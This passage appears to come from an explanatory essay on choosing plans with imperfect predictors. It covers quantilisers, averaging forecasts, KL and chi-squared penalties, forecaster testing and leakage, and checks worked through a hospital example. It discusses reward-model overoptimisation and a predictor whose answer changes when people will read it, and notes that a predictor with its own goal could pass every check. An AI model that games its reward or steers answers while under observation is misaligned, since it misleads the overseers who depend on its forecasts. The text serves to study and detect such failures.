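The simplest remedy is to consider fewer options. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, the plan with the best prediction is worth 1.6 when chosen from 100 plans and only 1.0 when chosen from 1,000. But with normal errors the managers would lose half a point by stopping at 100, and they may not know which kind of errors they have. Developers who optimise against a reward model have the same difficulty. They should stop when the true score peaks, but they can only find the peak by paying people to judge answers during optimisation.

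A quantiliser is a cleverer way to limit selection. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Taylor was concerned about systems that maximise an incomplete goal, such as making money on the stock market regardless of whether this causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a distribution of options that people already trust, such as the care plans the network's doctors write. It ranks these options by forecast and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01 and 1,000 plans, it picks one of the top ten.

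If the trusted distribution gives plan a a probability of γ(a), the quantiliser chooses it with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be any harm that the forecast leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

expected harm ≤ sum of [γ(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × the expected harm of an ordinary plan.

With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or whether harmful plans tend to have high forecasts. If one doctor's plan in a million would unexpectedly cause a disaster, the quantiliser picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 choices. If disastrous plans also have the highest forecasts, someone who picks the plan with the highest forecast out of a million has a 63% chance of getting a disastrous one.

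The table compares three ways to choose a plan. The last column shows the largest factor by which each one can raise a plan's probability relative to the trusted distribution.

| Method | True value, normal errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors | Largest increase in any plan's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1,000 times |
| Best of 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 100 times |
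| Random choice from the top 10 of 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 100 times |

The quantiliser does slightly better than the best of 100 and has the same limit on harm. With normal errors, it does 0.4 points worse than the best of 1,000 in exchange for that guaranteed limit.

The guarantee is weak if the baseline is already harmful. If an ordinary plan kills two people on average, a limit of 200 expected deaths is little protection. Risks also add up over repeated choices, so a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance per choice has about a 1 in 100 chance over 100 choices. In long tasks, if an agent picks from the top 1% at each of ten steps, the whole sequence can be 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, which makes the limit too loose to be useful. To avoid this, the agent would have to rank complete sequences, and there are far more of those to sample.

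A quantiliser also can't find a plan that no doctor would write. Choosing from a list of 1,000 plans is easy enough, but training a system to behave like a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a comment on a newsletter from Forethought.

### Asking several predictors

The managers could also average the forecasts of several predictors. If four predictors have independent normal errors, averaging reduces the variance of the error from 1 to 0.25. The best-looking of the 1,000 plans is then worth 2.9 instead of 2.3.

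Averaging forecasts helps less when errors are occasionally huge. Suppose two predictors forecast 12 and 0.5 for one plan, and 2.5 and 2.2 for another. The first plan has the higher average, 6.25 to 2.35. Under a pessimistic rule that scores each plan by its lowest forecast, the second plan wins, 2.2 to 0.5. A plan can win by error under this rule only if every predictor overrates it. With the heavy-tailed errors above, one predictor overrates a plan by more than 10 about once in 10,000 plans, and two independent predictors both do so about once in 100 million.

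Running more predictors takes more compute. Predictors also tend to disagree about unfamiliar plans, so a pessimistic rule will reject some excellent ones.

Predictors also tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from the same data. If the errors of any two of the four predictors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging raises the value of the chosen plan only from 2.3 to 2.4. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real people's judgements. When all the predictors share an error, their forecasts agree, so even the most pessimistic rule for combining them doesn't correct it.

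### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers also limit selection by penalizing a model for moving away from its original probabilities. They subtract β times the KL divergence from the average reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the original model, it raised the predicted score but not the gold score.

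If the errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail altogether. For example, a model might write an answer with a wildly mistaken score of one million once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 adds 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. By comparison, picking the better of two answers has a divergence of 0.19. The penalty barely increases, but the quality of the answers hasn't improved, because nearly all of them are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, there is always a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence.

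They also point out that a bounded reward prevents this. But differences above the bound then no longer affect the system's choices. That would make a bounded reward a bad way to train a stock-trading agent, because much of the agent's profit or loss may come from a few extreme days.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argued in 2024 that a penalty that compares actions can be ineffective, and proposed comparing how often the system ends up in each situation instead. Suppose an agent that manages the hospital's staff follows the old routine all year, except for one morning when it cancels the contract for home nursing. Almost all its actions are familiar, but it spends the rest of the year running a hospital with no home nurses. A penalty on situations would count every one of those days. Kwa and colleagues reply that the KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails when it compares situations.

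A stricter measure of distance avoids that weakness. The chi-squared divergence is the sum of (P − Q)²/Q, which grows very quickly when something rare becomes more common. For the model with the million-point answer it is about 100 million. It also limits how much errors can inflate the average forecast, since

increase in average error ≤ √(chi-squared divergence × variance of the errors under the trusted policy).

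If the errors have a variance of 1 and the developers keep the divergence below 0.25, errors can add at most 0.5 to the average forecast. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite. But the same inequality limits gains in true value. In the example with 1,000 plans, the managers could gain at most 0.5 over the doctors' usual plans, compared with 2.3 from choosing the highest forecast when errors were normally distributed.

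## Testing a question before relying on the answer

The correction for luck works only if the managers know how large the predictor's errors usually are, which they have to find out by testing it. The same tests can expose a badly written question. It makes sense to start with checks that need only old records and a few extra questions, and to leave until last those that cost money or withhold forecasts from patients.

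### Questions with known answers

The managers can ask about patients treated in 2022 and compare the forecasts with what happened. This shows how accurate and well calibrated the predictor is, and which kinds of patient it does badly on. The true answers should come from a better source than the records used in training. Suppose the forecasts add up to 600 deaths, matching the network's own records, but the national register lists 1,000. The predictor has then been forecasting recorded deaths rather than all deaths, and a check against the network's records would not have revealed the error.

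The cleanest tests use facts that nobody has published. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing a machine learning system, ran the experiments, and asked five leading language models to predict the effect of each change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions explained only about half of the variation in results and underestimated large effects by about 40%. They explained 94% of the variation for a system that classifies toxic comments but 39% for one that identifies dog breeds, so a good average can be a poor guide to accuracy on a new kind of question.

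Testers usually take questions that have already resolved and ask the predictor to answer as if from an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how such tests can overstate a model's accuracy. One problem is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a tester uses the question in 2025 because it has resolved. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

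Questions that testers write from news reports after the event have a similar fault, because newspapers report what happened much more often than what didn't. One such dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

A model tested on questions that have already resolved may find the answers if it can search the web. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved questions and searched Google for pages dated before each one opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo the figure was 55%. One of the pages was a 2016 article with a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with such leaks, a model that read only pages without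 leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer, it scored 0.11. *FutureSim* (2026) replaces live search with a folder of dated articles and adds each day's news as the simulated date advances.

The model may also remember the outcome from its training. Developers publish a cutoff date for the training data, but Paleka and his co-authors found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could describe a meeting in mid-November, though it may have guessed the date from earlier reports. Testers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five models only on events after their cutoffs, and four still did better on the earlier events. Models know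 more about the months just after their training ended than about later months, which can produce the same difference in scores as a leak.

Even a faint memory of an outcome can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, removing three-quarters of the error. To measure this effect, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the training cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes.

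The 2026 Metaculus tournaments asked about events that hadn't happened yet, so these leaks can't explain the bots' scores. Even with such questions, though, a model can copy the odds from a betting market. The questions can also be unbalanced. Half of the 6,402 questions in the version of the ForecastBench benchmark that Paleka and colleagues examined came from one database of armed conflicts. And many outcomes depend on the same few events. In September 2024, a forecaster that treated one outcome of the coming US election as certain would have had about an even chance of scoring very well on dozens of questions about 2025. Testing over several separate periods makes a forecaster less likely to win through this kind of luck.

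A test with known answers can cover only questions that someone can settle. A human simulator passes such a test as easily as a direct translator does, so passing can't show that a predictor will answer other questions honestly.

### Answers that should fit together

Consistency checks don't need outcomes, so they also work for questions about 2040 or about facts that nobody will ever learn. The managers ask the same question in different words, ask about the opposite event, and ask about combinations of events. Suppose A is "the network closes a ward next year" and B is "deaths rise next year". The predictor gives A a 40% chance, B a 50% chance if A happens, and both together a 30% chance. But

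P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2,

so at least one of the three answers is wrong. Anyone who could bet against the predictor at these odds would make $10 whatever happened.

| Bet | A and B happen | Only A happens | A doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if both happen | −$70 | +$30 | +$30 |
| Buy, for $20, a ticket that pays $50 if A happens | +$30 | +$30 | −$20 |
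| Buy, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if B happens, with a refund if A doesn't | +$50 | −$50 | $0 |
| Total | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses guaranteed profits of this kind to measure how inconsistent a model's answers are under ten rules. It counts answers as a failure if they are at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the tests that paired a question with its opposite, 56% of those that paired it with a rewording, and 41% of those like the ward example.

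Later models still have the problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search. Its forecasts for an event and the opposite event should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by a root-mean-square average of 22 percentage points.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models gave consistent probabilities. He gave them short records, such as a news source's past mistakes, and asked directly for the probability of a claim. He then asked for the probability that the source was careful, and for the probability of the claim if it was and if it wasn't. Together, these answers imply a second probability for the claim, which should match the first. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than two percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger average gaps, equivalent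 to about six points near 50%. Rewording the questions showed that these gaps had different causes. GLM's mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would help, but Gemini's persisted, so asking again wouldn't remove them.

A large gap is a useful warning. In all seven models, the direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the gap was large as when it was small.

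Making a predictor's answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. A predictor that answers 50% to everything passes the tests with opposites and rewordings, though it fails the one with A and B, because 50% of 50% is 25%. In the 2024 experiments, adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules didn't reliably make them more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model without special training to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, the results were perfectly consistent, but their Brier score was 4% worse. They then trained a model to weigh the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts, which cut the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. So when two answers conflict, it is worth reading the arguments for each before averaging them.

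A predictor can also give consistent answers while forecasting the wrong thing. If it has learned to forecast recorded deaths instead of all deaths, it may give a patient whose true risk of dying is 30% an 18% chance of dying, however the managers word the question, and an 82% chance of surviving. These answers are consistent because probabilities of recorded deaths obey the same rules as probabilities of deaths.

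### A second measurement, held back

The managers can test whether a proxy still tracks the goal by paying for a better measure of the goal and checking it occasionally, without using it in training or to choose plans. If the proxy keeps improving while the better measure stalls or gets worse, that is a sign that the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

Yang, Guo and colleagues did this in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) while training a language model to answer medical questions. A cheap AI judge scored every answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

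The size of the gap between the judges proves little, because one may be harsher. But a judge who is always ten points too harsh lowers the whole curve and can't make it turn downwards. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's mistakes might have changed as the model changed, so they also looked at the answers, which had become more like templates. Their remedy, leaving out a random part of the criteria at each step, reduced the later decline but didn't prevent it.

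*Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking a running correlation between the proxy and the true score. The correlation should stay near 1, and a drift towards zero is a warning. This wouldn't catch a fault that was there from the beginning. If the hospital's records always miss 400 deaths, the recorded and true totals can still rise and fall together perfectly, so the managers also need to compare the totals themselves.

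They also need to check often enough. In a small mathematical model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.68 as selection got stronger, then fell towards 0.10. Someone who checked only near the peak would have seen a high reward and missed the decline.

Chance limits which changes the managers can detect. With 10,000 patients and a 10% risk of death, the number of deaths per year has a standard deviation of about 30, and the difference between two years has a standard deviation of about 42. The managers would probably miss 20 extra deaths, but they would notice if recorded deaths fell from 600 to 450 while the register stayed near 1,000. If they start choosing plans by the register count, it becomes part of what they are optimising, and they need another measure that they don't use to choose plans.

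### Answers that people will and won't read

A predictor's answer may depend on whether anyone will read it. The managers can test this by asking the question twice in separate sessions, once stating that staff will see the forecast and once stating that nobody will.

The meaning of a difference between the private and public answers depends on the question. If the correct answer can't depend on whether anyone reads it, as with which component of a machine is faulty, any systematic difference is a bad sign. For the bank, an honest predictor might say 12% in private and 10% in public, since both would be accurate. A public answer of 100% would be a bad sign. A public answer of 90% would be accurate but disastrous, so someone also has to check whether another accurate answer would lead to a better outcome. When the predictor chooses its answer from a list, the comparison tests Armstrong and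 O'Rourke's condition for their low-bandwidth oracle, that publishing the choice must not change which choice is best.

A predictor that gives two identical answers may still be steering. It may not believe the statement, or it may have learned to give the same steering answer every time.

The managers can also compare what happens to patients. The method in *Actions Have Consequences* assigns predictions at random and looks for a difference in outcomes. If the event has probability a after one prediction and b after the other, each group needs about

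N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

people. If a forecast cuts a patient's risk from 30% to 15%, 60 patients in each group are enough. If it cuts the average risk from 10% to 9.5%, each group needs about 27,000, and the network treats 10,000 patients a year. Even groups of these sizes would reveal the effect only about half the time.

Few doctors would agree to give patients random forecasts. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) suggests calculating no forecast for a random holdout group of patients. Its example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. Women in the holdout group would get the best ordinary care without the score, and developers would use their outcomes to update the score. Patients who went untreated despite a high score can't replace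 this group, because doctors had some reason not to treat them.

This sounds unfair to the women in the group, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout group, the score gradually becomes wrong for everybody. Under their assumptions, the total harm from using holdout groups grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large has only about four times the harm. Whatever the size of the group, the managers should compare deaths as well as accuracy, because accuracy can improve while a forecast is doing harm.

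### The hospital question, checked

The managers' first draft of the question was "Which of our 50 care plans will lead to the fewest recorded deaths within a year of treatment?" They intended to score the predictor against their own records and adopt the plan with the best forecast. Suppose the checks turn out as follows.

| Check | What the managers find | What they change |
| --- | --- | --- |
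| Known answers | Forecasts for 2022 add up to 600 deaths, against 1,000 in the register. They are almost perfect for deaths on the wards, because the files include a form that staff fill in after a death. | They train and score the predictor on the register, and remove everything written after the day of treatment. |
| Consistency | Under a plan to phone patients at home, the predictor forecasts 7.5% mortality. It also gives a 20% chance of a nurse shortage, with 12% mortality if there is one and 7.5% if there isn't, which implies 8.4%. | The question states how many nurses the plan will have. |
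| Second measurement | In a trial of another plan, deaths fall, but the share of patients who can look after themselves drops from 70% to 60% in interviews with 400 patients a year. | They drop that plan and keep interviewing. |
| Influence | One patient's forecast is 30% if nobody will read it and 15% if nurses will, because they would phone her. | They ask about each plan separately, and staff don't see forecasts for individual patients. |

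*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also supports naming the plan in the question as the remedy for forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Hiding the individual forecasts keeps nurses from taking more care with a patient because of her forecast.

The phone plan now has the best forecast, and the question becomes: "If a lottery assigns this patient to the phone plan, with the stated number of nurses, how likely is the national death register to list her on 31 March 2029 as having died within 365 days of her treatment in 2027?" The managers ask the same about the current plan. They use the Brier score to grade the forecast for the plan each patient actually gets. The predictor trains only on patients from before anyone used its forecasts, so training can't reward it for steering the choice of plan.

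The managers use the forecasts to choose which plan to trial, and the register to decide whether the network keeps it. Before the trial, they correct the forecasts for luck. Suppose the tests on old cases showed that forecasts for whole plans have errors with a standard deviation of one point, and that the plans' true mortality rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of half a point. The correction then keeps only a fifth of the forecast improvement, so the managers should expect about 950 deaths a year under the phone plan rather than the forecast 750.

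Some risk remains. The register misses patients who die abroad, and interviews with 400 people will miss rare harms. A predictor that had learned a goal of its own could have passed every check if passing served that goal. The trial may also mislead. If the phone plan were truly better by half a point, a trial with 5,000 patients on each plan would still show it as worse than the current one about one time in five. The managers could reduce that chance by running the trial for several more years, but half of their patients would spend those years on the worse plan.
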